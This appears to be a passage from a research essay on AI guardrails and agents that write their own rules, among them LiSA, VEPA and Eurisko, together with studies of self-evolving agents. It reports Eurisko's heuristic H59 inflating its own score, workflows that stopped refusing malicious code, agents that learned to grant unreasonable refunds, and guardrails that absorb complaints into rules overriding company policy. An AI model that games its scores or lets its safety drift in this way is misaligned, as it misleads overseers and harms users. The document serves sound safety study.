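All of these changes help with the objective, but if a council had adopted the 15 km/h limit, all except the lower fine would contradict its rule. The council may have wanted quiet streets as well as short trips. The analysis assumes that the software knows the reasons behind each norm, a strong assumption for most by-laws. The analysis is also preliminary and includes no experiments.

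### Guardrails that learn from complaints

Guardrails for AI agents face a version of this problem, because what an agent may do often depends on where it works. An earlier system, AGrail, keeps a list of safety checks and updates it from its own mistakes. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) argues that a checklist is too coarse where similar cases need different answers. PolicyBank starts from a policy written in ordinary language and refines it through corrections. But *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does this in testing before release, so PolicyBank doesn't modify itself in use.

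LiSA writes and revises its own rules, which it stores as policies in a memory that its guardrail can consult. The guardrail is a small language model that answers "allow" or "refuse", and its parameters never change. Suppose an employee's agent tries to tell an outside colleague the date of a public conference, and the guardrail refuses because the employee works on confidential projects. The employee then reports the refusal as a mistake.

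At the end of each day, LiSA sends all that day's reports to a larger language model, which writes at most three policies. LiSA instructs the model to keep the policies concise and general, and to leave out names and other details of the case. One policy from testing reads, "Professionals can share non-sensitive, general information regardless of their confidential roles." The full entry adds that they must not disclose protected personal or proprietary data, and gives event schedules and general techniques as examples of what they may share.

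In this step, a complaint about one decision becomes a rule. The employee objected to a refusal about a conference date, but the policy covers every professional with a confidential role. If a law firm had forbidden its lawyers to say which events they attend with clients, the policy would contradict that rule, even though no one at the firm had decided to change it.

LiSA then merges policies that mean nearly the same thing. A separate program converts each policy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups policies with similar lists and keeps the most typical wording from each group. This repeats at every refresh, so an old policy can be merged into a new group and its wording dropped.

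### Local exceptions

General policies fail when similar cases need different answers. For example, sharing information with a coworker is often fine, but it may be wrong if the information concerns a client's insurance and the coworker has no need to know. LiSA looks for these conflicts by grouping reported cases by meaning. If a group contains both a case that should have been allowed and one that should have been refused, LiSA writes two local rules for the group, one for allowing and one for refusing, which list the features that distinguish the two kinds of case.

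One such group concerned people telling others that a friend named Ben had attended a lecture. The cases to allow typically involved a public lecture or an interfaith dialogue, while the cases to refuse involved fringe groups with radical beliefs, which is a sensible distinction. But LiSA also listed a difference in the reason for sharing: "Emily expressed concern vs. Sarah shared her growing fears." It is hard to see why sharing out of concern should be allowed but sharing out of fear refused. The contrast probably comes from the wording of a few examples, much as the clerk's fines happened to fall near the station.

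For each new request, LiSA retrieves up to two general policies and two local rules that resemble it, along with a few similar past cases. The small model must assess whether each one applies before it decides. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the guardrail decides as it would without a memory. A language model therefore interprets the rules each time, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

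### How much evidence is enough?

A policy that has been right once has a perfect record, but that is little reason to trust it. LiSA therefore holds back each general policy until enough cases support it. For a policy m, let s be the number of cases that support it and c the number that contradict it. Its confidence is

Conf(m) = Q_δ(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)).

The beta distribution describes what the policy's true accuracy might be. With no evidence, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each case shifts the distribution toward higher or lower values. Q_δ is the value that the accuracy falls below with probability δ. Under this model, with δ = 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the policy's accuracy is higher than Conf(m).

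If nothing contradicts the policy, the formula reduces to δ^(1/(s+1)), where s is the number of supporting cases. For δ = 0.1, one supporting case gives 0.1^(1/2), or 0.32, and ten give 0.1^(1/11), or 0.81. LiSA uses the stricter value δ = 0.05 and passes a policy to the guardrail only if the policy's confidence is at least 0.55.

| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Share correct | Confidence at δ = 0.1 | Confidence at δ = 0.05 |
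|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With no contradictions, a policy needs five supporting cases to pass, and four fall just short. A single contradiction raises the requirement to seven. Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected error of any policy that passes, but at these settings the bound is 50%, no better than random guessing. Most policies that pass should do much better, since five supporting cases and no contradictions give an expected accuracy of 6/7, or about 86%.

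The counts that go into the formula are less reliable than the formula itself. A new policy starts with one supporting case for every report from that day whose corrected answer matches its own, whatever the report was about. If users report six wrong refusals in one day on six unrelated subjects, a policy based on the complaint about the conference would start with six supporting cases and pass the gate at once. A mix of wrong refusals and wrong permissions has the opposite effect, because unrelated reports with the opposite corrected answer count as contradictions.

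Merging can inflate the counts further, because LiSA adds up the counts of the policies it merges, and policies written on the same day start with credit for the same reports. For the policy about professionals, LiSA records 170 supporting cases and two contradictions. These are unlikely to be 172 separate mistakes, since the guardrail handled only 500 requests in the privacy simulations and received reports only about those it got wrong.

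Local rules have no gate. Kim and colleagues reason that a gate would block the warnings these rules are meant to give, because cases on opposite sides of a boundary always contradict each other. But one wrong report among several correct ones is enough to make a group look mixed, so a single mistaken user can create a local exception.

### What happens when users are wrong

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether it is appropriate to share information, and AgentHarm covers harmful requests to AI agents. For the privacy benchmarks, the guardrail handled 50 cases a day for ten simulated days and received reports after each day on the cases it had got wrong. The researchers then scored it on 500 other cases using macro-F1, where a perfect score is 1. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for "allow" and "refuse" decisions, so a guardrail can't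 do well by refusing everything.

They compared LiSA with the unaided guardrail, with AGrail and with two memory systems that they adapted for the purpose. Synapse looks up similar past cases and writes no policies, while ReasoningBank writes general policies but has neither local rules nor a gate. To imitate unreliable users, the researchers also reversed a random 10% or 20% of the corrected labels. These are the average scores at the end of the simulation:

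| Labels flipped | Unaided guardrail | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

With accurate feedback, ReasoningBank performs far better than Synapse because each of its general policies helps with many cases. When 20% of the labels are flipped, it performs worse than Synapse because a policy based on wrong feedback causes errors in many cases.

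The gate accounts for most of LiSA's resistance to bad feedback. At 20% noise, LiSA without a gate scores 0.854, slightly below ReasoningBank. A gate based only on the share of correct cases raises the score to 0.883, and one that uses the beta formula raises it to 0.917. With accurate feedback, the gate has little effect on the average score, which is 0.959 without it. The local rules contribute more, since removing them lowers the score to 0.931.

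The quality of the model that writes the policies also matters. When the researchers replaced that model with the small one used as the guardrail, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.915, even though every label was correct.

The simulated users in this test never complained about a correct decision, so the noise was milder than it will probably be with real users. Reports came only from cases that the guardrail had decided wrongly, and because there are only two possible answers, a flipped label endorsed the guardrail's mistake. A real employee who wants a file may well report a correct refusal as an error, and so may everyone else in the department who wants it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, and a gate that counts supporting cases offers little protection when many people make the same mistake.

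### Rules that a program can check

LiSA's policies are English sentences, so no program can prove that two of them disagree. VEPA instead stores its rules in a formal language. A small language model first converts each event, such as an attempt to send an email, into a form with a fixed set of fields, including the actor, action, data and recipient. The model fills each field with a value from a fixed list, or with "unknown" if it can't determine the value. A rule pairs a condition φ on these fields with a decision d, either "allow" or "refuse".

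This makes it possible to define exactly what can go wrong with an update. Nguyen and colleagues use three definitions:

- The scope of a rule means the same as before, with events as the cases: Scope(r) = {e : e satisfies φ_r}.
- Two rules r and r′ conflict if they give opposite decisions on at least one possible event, that is, if d_r ≠ d_r′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅.
- A regression is also what it was for the parking software, except that it includes events that the old policy decided correctly and the new one leaves undecided.

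After each round of feedback, a larger language model receives the events that the current rules got wrong or left open, and some they got right. It proposes changes through five operations: add a rule, delete one, rewrite one, split one into narrower rules, or merge several into one. A conventional program, the verifier, rejects any proposal with a malformed or conflicting rule and returns the offending case to the language model.

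VEPA scores each surviving proposal on how many failures it repairs and how well it preserves past successes. It tries up to 30 proposals per round, keeps those that no other proposal beats on both scores, and from these selects the one whose lower score is highest. It will therefore accept some regressions if the update repairs enough failures, but it never accepts a conflict.

### An auditor asks for a confidential file

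Suppose a company's guardrail has learned the rule "refuse to send confidential data to outsiders". Users complain that it keeps blocking the company's auditors, so the language model proposes a new rule, "allow auditors". The verifier checks whether the two rules conflict by comparing the values each rule accepts, field by field.

| Field | "Refuse confidential data to outsiders" | "Allow auditors" | Values that satisfy both |
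|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data | confidential | any | confidential |
| Recipient's affiliation | external | any | external |
| Recipient's role | any | auditor | auditor |

The two rules share at least one value in every field, so they both cover some event, in this case a confidential file on its way to an external auditor. One rule forbids it and the other allows it. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this event as the reason. The check is quick because it only compares short lists of values. It finds the overlap even if no such event has ever occurred.

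The language model now tries splitting the old rule into two narrower ones, "refuse confidential data to outsiders who are not auditors" and "allow confidential data to outsiders who are auditors". The roles no longer overlap, which removes the conflict. The split also drops the general permission for auditors, which was too broad because it would have allowed any action with an auditor as the recipient, including a payment.

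The old rule ignored roles, so it refused to send the file even when the guardrail didn't know the recipient's role. VEPA treats "unknown" as a value like any other, so "not an auditor" would be true of a recipient whose role is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues warn against this, instructing the language model not to let missing information accidentally satisfy a negative condition. If the model follows that advice here, neither new rule covers this recipient, and a request that the old rule refused is left undecided. This is a regression by their definition, and VEPA will detect it only if the records contain such an event.

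### Statistical authority

A rule that passes the verifier has no effect until enough evidence supports it. VEPA checks this in what Nguyen and colleagues call the authority layer. It runs the rule over every past labelled event, counts how often the rule agrees with the label, and uses a beta distribution to estimate the rule's error rate. The rule becomes active when the median estimate is at most 5%. This takes 13 supporting events with no contradictions, about 32 with one contradiction, or about 51 with two. If later feedback contradicts an active rule often enough, VEPA deactivates it.

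VEPA counts only events within a rule's scope, so a rule can't gain credit from unrelated reports, as it can in LiSA. VEPA also requires more evidence. A LiSA policy that passes with five supporting cases has a median estimated error of 11%, more than twice what VEPA allows.

In the auditor example, the gate delays the new permission until it has 13 supporting events, and the records may contain only five. The old refusal no longer exists, so the prohibition can end before the permission takes effect. In the meantime, no active rule covers confidential files for external auditors, and the operator's fallback, such as a language model that judges each case, decides whether to allow access.

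### How well the rules worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent behaviour from the benchmarks ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. Each test started with no rules. In every round, VEPA judged a batch of new events, then received the right answers for half of them and updated its rules.

Active rules, none of them written by a person, decided a steadily growing share of new events. This share, called coverage, rose from zero to about 80% on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench by the last round.

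On the events its rules covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the next best method, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the next best. ATBench has almost equal numbers of events to allow and to refuse, so a score of 0.76 means roughly one decision in four was wrong. Yet each active rule had passed a gate that required an estimated median error of 5% or less.

The gate evidently makes rules look better than they are. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a likely reason is that VEPA judges each new rule partly on the events that prompted the language model to write it. A rule written to fit 13 events will agree with those 13. They suggest judging a rule only on evidence that played no part in creating it, which would slow the growth in coverage. Errors in converting events to forms may also contribute, because neither the verifier nor the gate checks the forms.

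Other tests mixed the three benchmarks, to imitate a workplace where the risks keep changing.

| Mixed benchmarks | AGrail | LiSA | VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 10 rounds | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Score after 10 rounds, 10% of labels flipped | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Score after 20 rounds | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Previously correct decisions that became wrong | 7.5% | 8.5% | 3.8% |

VEPA leads throughout, but the first two rows again include only events that its rules covered. When Nguyen and colleagues let a language model decide the remaining events, the combined system still did best. LiSA led AGrail by about 0.10 in tests by LiSA's designers, but here its lead shrinks to 0.02 in the first row and disappears with flipped labels, so it is doubtful that the advantage carries over to other kinds of cases. The two papers share four authors, so the smaller lead is unlikely to reflect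 bias against LiSA.

Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's score by 0.13 points, by far the largest drop in the ablation tests, where the researchers took out one component at a time. Replacing the broad search with one that kept only the latest proposal lowered the score by 0.04, and removing the authority gate lowered it by 0.03. These tests counted every undecided event as wrong, so the scores reflect coverage as well as accuracy.

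### Who adopts the rule?

In LiSA, users report mistakes, a language model writes policies, and a formula determines when to use them. In VEPA, a language model proposes changes, the verifier checks them, and another formula activates them. Neither process includes a step where someone with the power to make rules reads and adopts a new rule. The "authority" in VEPA's authority layer is a statistical estimate. Inactive rules stay on file for auditing, but VEPA doesn't require anyone to audit them.

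People do make some of the decisions. An operator chooses the thresholds and, in VEPA, also the fields and values that rules may mention. Installing such a guardrail arguably gives it permission to make rules, much as one of Hart's rules of change would. But that permission doesn't specify any rules about auditors or conference dates. The users who send in reports come closest to deciding what those rules should be, and an ordinary employee who objects to a refusal has no power to change company policy.

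The verifier can't make up for this, because it tests only whether the rules are consistent with one another. A rule set containing only "allow confidential data to outsiders" would pass. The evidence gate tests rules against user feedback, so it would catch that rule if users objected to its results. Neither check compares a rule with any policy the company has adopted. If staff find a security policy annoying and consistently report its enforcement as a mistake, a guardrail can learn a rule that contradicts the policy and passes every check.

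Research on multi-agent systems shows that designers can include a human approval step. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) proposes a design in which ordinary agents may request a new norm but can't create one. Specialised agents draft it, discuss it and vote, and a final authority called the Oracle accepts or rejects the result. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a person should authorise the change where the system deals directly with people or could do catastrophic harm. They did not implement the design, and one of its aims is to reduce the need for human intervention, but it still provides for human approval, which LiSA and VEPA lack.

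There is a good case for letting guardrails learn, as LiSA and VEPA do. Nobody can write down every local norm about who may know what in advance, and a fixed guardrail will be too strict in some offices and too lax in others. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the fixed guardrail scored 0.818 and never improved. Complaints are also scarce, and retraining a model for each one is often impractical.

This explains why the rules have to change after release, but not why they have to change without anyone's approval. LiSA's language model writes at most three general policies a day, which a manager could read in a minute, although the local rules would add to the reading. If changes needed approval, a mistaken refusal might continue until the manager approved the correction.

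All of these results come from simulations. No company's staff sent in the reports, and because the researchers replayed recorded cases, the agents didn't change their behaviour in response to the guardrail. The benchmarks supply a right answer for every event, so A(x), in the notation used earlier, is never "undecided". In a real office it often would be, and a complaint about such a case can show only that somebody would have preferred a different rule, not that the guardrail broke an existing one.

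## What goes wrong when a system keeps the rules it writes?

Programs that write their own rules go back more than forty years. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko, a program that wrote heuristics (rules of thumb) and used them to write more. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes each heuristic as a record with conditions, actions and a score called its Worth, which could reach about 1,000 and rose as the heuristic proved useful. The program favoured heuristics with a high Worth, and heuristics could change any other record, including other heuristics. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, each record also named its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but the names of heuristics appeared more and more often as the program ran.

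One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why, so he monitored it. Whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of its discoverers. This kind of trick was hard to prevent, because heuristics that could change any of the program's code could also change any safeguard in it. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the heuristics couldn't modify it.

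Eurisko is best known for designing fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. But Lenat stepped in after every twelve hours or so of running time to delete heuristics he thought invalid and reward those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

H59 survived because it scored well, although it did nothing useful. Recent experiments have found less blatant cases of this in AI agents. They have also found three other failures: agents apply a lesson from a few cases too widely, keep a rule after it has stopped being true, or change a little at a time until the total change is large. Most of these agents do tasks such as trading or writing code, and don't enforce rules on anyone. Their "rules" are usually written lessons that they store after one task and read before the next.

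### A lesson from too few cases

Ships armed with energy guns kept losing, so Eurisko formed the heuristic that a weapon unable to hit anything at one of the game's two ranges isn't worth having in large numbers. But they lost mainly because most ships had enough armour to stop energy guns. Lenat thought the heuristic was good anyway, though it would presumably have been wrong about a short-range weapon that could pierce armour.

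*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mistake in a simulated customer service agent. The agent, built on the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, stored its past conversations and their ratings, and looked up relevant ones when a new customer arrived. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A single case can therefore have this effect, but one simulation can't establish how often it does.

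The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated what had earned good ratings and so acted against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, a medical assistant told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe. But the researchers had designed the histories to mislead, so the 60% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how common such records are.

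In another example, closer to rule enforcement, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. Its definition of personal data suited customer records, but the agent reused it without checking whether it suited medical records.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such lessons carry over to new situations. Its benchmark, EvoPathBench, has 1,800 streams of five trading tasks each, in simulated markets based partly on real trading data. The language models Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 do the trading. After each task, the agent may revise its written rules, but the model stays fixed. The researchers then freeze a copy of the rules and test it on tasks that the agent never learns from.

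Some of these tests closely resemble the learning tasks, while others change how the agent sees the market or which opponents it faces. The score is the agent's return minus penalties for breaking trading limits. Each row of the table is a different method of writing and revising rules, and the values show how its score differs from that of an agent that keeps no rules, apparently in percentage points.

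| Method | Similar tests | Changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 |

Every method does worse on the changed tests, and with three of them the agent would have done better without any rules.

For example, after a single task, Trace2Skill produced a rule to sell when the price is about 2.7% or more above two estimates of the asset's value. One task isn't enough evidence that 2.7% is the right threshold. SkillGrad, also after one task, wrote a "mandatory" procedure that includes cancelling unfilled orders, although agents in this benchmark can only place buy and sell orders.

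The weaker results on changed tests weren't due to bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested one set of rules written by SkillBoost, the best method, 50 times each on one similar task and one changed task. An agent with the rules beat an agent without them in 43 of the runs on the similar task, but lost in 48 of the runs on the changed one.

### A rule that outlives its reason

In *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier paper, Lenat warned that a useful heuristic can become invalid as the world changes. This soon happened to Eurisko. The tournament's organisers changed the rules after its first win, and many of its designs and design rules became useless or illegal. Its more general heuristics mostly survived, including the heuristic that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat knew about the new rules and set Eurisko to work on them, but a deployed agent may have to notice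 a change for itself.

A third of the streams in EvoPathBench test whether agents can do this. The market follows one relationship for the first three tasks and the opposite one for the last two. The agent sees prices and its own results, but not the settings that changed. Lin and colleagues test the agent's rules under the new relationship before the agent has encountered it, after one task with it and after two. Each score is again the difference between the agent's result and that of an agent without rules.

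| Method | Before | After one task | After two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | +0.03 | −0.56 | +0.44 |
| SkillGrad | −0.33 | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| SkillBoost | −0.28 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.63 | −0.16 | +0.09 |

SkillOpt got worse and then improved, while SkillBoost improved and then lost the gain. None of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't reliably show that any method replaces an outdated rule. It doesn't prove that they all fail to, either. Two tasks that contradict a rule, after three that support it, are weak evidence against it, and a cautious agent might reasonably wait for more before replacing it.

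Single-Evidence Memory, which can replace a rule after one task, recovered the most ground but had the worst score of any method on the similar tests, at −0.46. An agent that can replace rules this quickly may also be quick to adopt bad ones.

Safeguards can also keep an old rule in place. SkillBoost tests each proposed set of rules on past tasks and accepts it only if fewer than 25% of them get worse. Lin and colleagues describe one update, made just after the relationship had reversed, in which the agent had not yet saved any rules. These are three of the four proposals, with the change in score that each produced:

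| Proposal | Average of earlier tasks | New task | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.68 | +3.38 | +0.34 |
| B | −2.94 | +12.14 | +0.83 |
| C | +5.29 | −8.92 | +1.74 |

The averages imply three earlier tasks plus the new one, so a single task that got worse was 25% of the total, enough to block a proposal. SkillBoost rejected all three proposals, including B, which did by far the best on the new task. Choosing the proposal with the highest overall average would have been no better, because that was C, which did badly on the new task.

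Enforcement software would have the same problem whenever the law changes. If the council in the parking example extends the limit from two hours to three, software that correctly allows a stay of two and a half hours will give a different result from every old case in which such a stay led to a fine. These differences will look like regressions until someone corrects the old cases.

An outdated rule can also remain in an updated document. A later version of Trace2Skill's rules allowed the agent to sell a little when the price stayed between 1.5% and 2.7% too high, but it kept an earlier rule that a difference below about 2% should not trigger a sale. The two rules conflict when the price is 1.7% too high. VEPA's verifier would reject two formal rules that conflicted like this, but Trace2Skill's rules are in English, and the agent's language model has to choose between them each time.

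### A good score for the wrong reason

H59 got an undeserved score by tampering with the records, but a rule can also get one without tampering. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. AFlow tried variations over 20 rounds, and the researchers selected the one that scored best on a set of programming problems. In the winning workflow, the agent wrote three separate answers and a final step combined them or chose among them.

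With this workflow, which looks harmless, the agent refused only 5.6% of the researchers' requests for malicious code, compared with 36.3% before. The final step tended to select more detailed answers. In one example, it selected a program that would communicate with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. Detail probably helps with ordinary programming problems, and the score AFlow was maximising didn't take harm into account.

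Even a score that measures the right thing can mislead if it comes from too few tests. Suppose an agent proposes four equally good rules and scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of one point. On average, the rule with the highest score will look about one point better than it is. Proposing more rules makes this worse, because the largest error among them tends to be larger.

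Lin and colleagues found something similar when they increased the number of proposals per update from one to four. The best proposal improved by 0.50 points, but the gap between it and the one the agent saved grew. Scores on changed tests fell by 1.46 points, although scores on similar tests rose slightly.

They also tested two safeguards. A proposal had to improve the score on the agent's own tests, and it could not worsen the results on too many of them. They then checked every proposal on new tasks.

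| Measure | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests agree with the new tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that help on new tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Helpful proposals that the agent accepts | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful updates | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that safeguards work mainly by reducing the number of accepted updates, since the agent's own tests predicted results on new tasks no better than before. This seems slightly too harsh, because the share of accepted updates that helped more than tripled and scores on changed tests rose by 1.42 points. But in a benefits office, a missed improvement could mean the software keeps refusing people who qualify.

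### Small changes that add up

Some models train themselves on tasks they make up. Shao and colleagues ran one such method, Absolute-Zero, for 200 steps on programming tasks and tested the model's response to harmful requests every ten steps. Its safety declined gradually, even though the training tasks contained nothing overtly harmful. Additional safety training raised the share of harmful requests that an Absolute-Zero model handled safely from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

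Stored lessons can have a larger effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software problems and summarising what had worked. Afterwards, its refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in seven language models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents stored lessons only from harmless tasks, such as using websites and doing simulated household chores. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks. In the household setting, they repeated the test every 20 steps. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose sharply at the start and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued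 to decline.

One possible explanation is that stored lessons make the prompt longer, and long prompts can confuse a model. To test this, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that five of the models carried out.

| Model | No stored lessons | With stored lessons | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
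| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Giving GPT-4o more lessons from completed tasks at once made it less safe, although each lesson was harmless by itself. Length made little difference, so the content of the lessons must have been responsible. Zhao and colleagues argue that such lessons teach an agent how to get things done, but not when to stop.

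Some of the increase came from stored lessons that corrected the agent's output format, rather than from a loss of caution. The agent had previously failed at these harmful tasks because it wrote its output in the wrong format. Format correction was the main cause in 39% of the household cases in which Claude-4.5-Sonnet went from safe to unsafe, though it was less common in most other models.

The early jump in these results, like the one in the refund simulation, shows that drift can be sudden, so a yearly audit might come long after most of the damage is done.

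New rules can also interfere with old ones. In another third of the EvoPathBench streams, the agent learns one kind of task and then three unrelated kinds, and the researchers test it on the first kind before and after the unrelated learning. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the agent without rules, which has nothing to forget and so varies only by chance. But when SkillOpt's score fell, it fell by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent without rules, a difference that doesn't show up in how often the scores fell.

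The order of the tasks also matters. In a small test with the same five tasks, SkillOpt scored 5.6 points above the agent without rules when the tasks ran in their original order, and 3.9 points below it when they ran in reverse. If enforcement software behaved like this, two benefit offices that received the same claims in different orders could end up with different rules.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, proposes treating safety as something that every update must preserve. The test for an update from an agent's current state, A_t, to its next state, A_{t+1}, is whether it keeps properties such as where a piece of information came from, where it applies and what it is allowed to influence.

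For example, an agent might read this sentence on a web page: "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more." At that point, it is an unverified claim. If the agent stores it as the user's preference, it affects later decisions for that user, and if it becomes a general policy, it affects everyone. The words stay the same, but their scope and authority grow with each step. Chen and colleagues stress that success in one task is evidence that a lesson is useful but does not give the agent permission to apply it more widely.

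If every update fully preserved a property, the system would still have it after any number of updates. This isn't guaranteed when the check on each update tolerates small losses. In the parking example, each of ten small updates wrongly fines two more badge holders. A check that allows two new errors would pass all ten updates if it compared each version with the one before, but it would stop the second update if it compared each version with the original. Either way, the check covers only the requirements that someone has thought to include, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also found little research on repairing the later rules and decisions that resulted from a bad update.

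### When self-revision helps

Eurisko sometimes corrected its own mistakes. It once broadened a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never useful in the additional cases. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. In the end, only two remained, one in modified form.

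Eurisko once wrote a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-written, and by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

In EvoPathBench, SkillBoost improved results on both similar and changed tests. After unrelated learning, it lost an average of 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for the agent without rules. The researchers who built the benchmark also designed SkillBoost, so an independent test would be welcome. The readable rules SkillBoost wrote for Qwen3.8-Max also raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by 1.96 points, nearly as much as the 2.19 points it gained from training on the larger model's trading records.

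In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents that also stored lessons from refusing harmful tasks behaved more safely, but they refused more harmless tasks too.

### Would enforcement software fail in the same way?

None of these experiments tested a system that decides benefit claims or issues fines. A trading agent gets a score after every task, but a benefits agency may never find out whether a refusal was right. Shao's and Zhao's teams used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at screening what they learn from experience.

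Agents' growing willingness to act is the finding least likely to carry over directly to enforcement software, because it arises from learning from completed tasks. Enforcement software would more likely drift towards whatever is recorded as success. A guardrail whose feedback comes mainly from people it has refused could become too permissive, while a fraud detection system that is credited for each fraud it finds could start to flag too many legitimate cases. No study here tests either prediction.

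Guardrails such as LiSA are probably also prone to overly broad lessons, because they too rely on a language model to turn a few cases into general rules. But LiSA requires more support before using a policy than most of these agents do.

Any system that tests its updates on past decisions risks keeping outdated rules. Enforcement agencies have one advantage over the trading agents: a law usually changes on a known date, so staff can then correct or remove the old cases. But they get no notice when the facts change, for instance when electric scooters start to fill the parking bays.

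Misleading scores have already appeared in a guardrail, VEPA, whose rules were wrong far more often on new events than the test they had passed suggested. Something like H59 could also arise in enforcement. Suppose a system like Michigan's MiDAS revised its own rules and ranked them by how many frauds each one found. A rule that treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud would rank near the top, because each unanswered questionnaire would count as a fraud found. Lenat's solution would not help, because the rule would not need to change the code that calculates the score.

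## Can a specification fix a system's scope in advance?

A specification that settled every case in advance would leave no gaps for the software to fill. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have each given reasons to think no text can do this. But their arguments mostly concern what rules mean or whether they serve their purpose, and a designer can limit which cases software decides without settling what every word in a rule means.

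### A truck on a pedestal

In 1958 Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, and Hart said such cases form the core of the word's meaning. He called the debatable cases around that core, such as bicycles and toy cars, the "penumbra". The word alone doesn't settle whether the rule covers them, so someone has to decide.

Hart later called this feature of rules open texture, a term that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". A vague word such as "heap" already has unclear cases, since people disagree about small piles of sand. A word with open texture may have none today, but it could always acquire some. Chemists have tests for gold that settle every sample found so far, but Waismann pointed out that a substance could turn up that passes all these tests and also gives off a new kind of radiation. Nothing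 in the way people have used the word "gold" determines whether it would apply to that substance.

The argument against a complete specification has three premises: rules use general words for things in the world, people settle the use of a word only for the situations they have considered, and new situations will arise. If all three are true, there will eventually be a case that the rule doesn't settle, so that A(x), in the notation used earlier, is undecided. The electric scooter is one such case for a park rule written in 1958.

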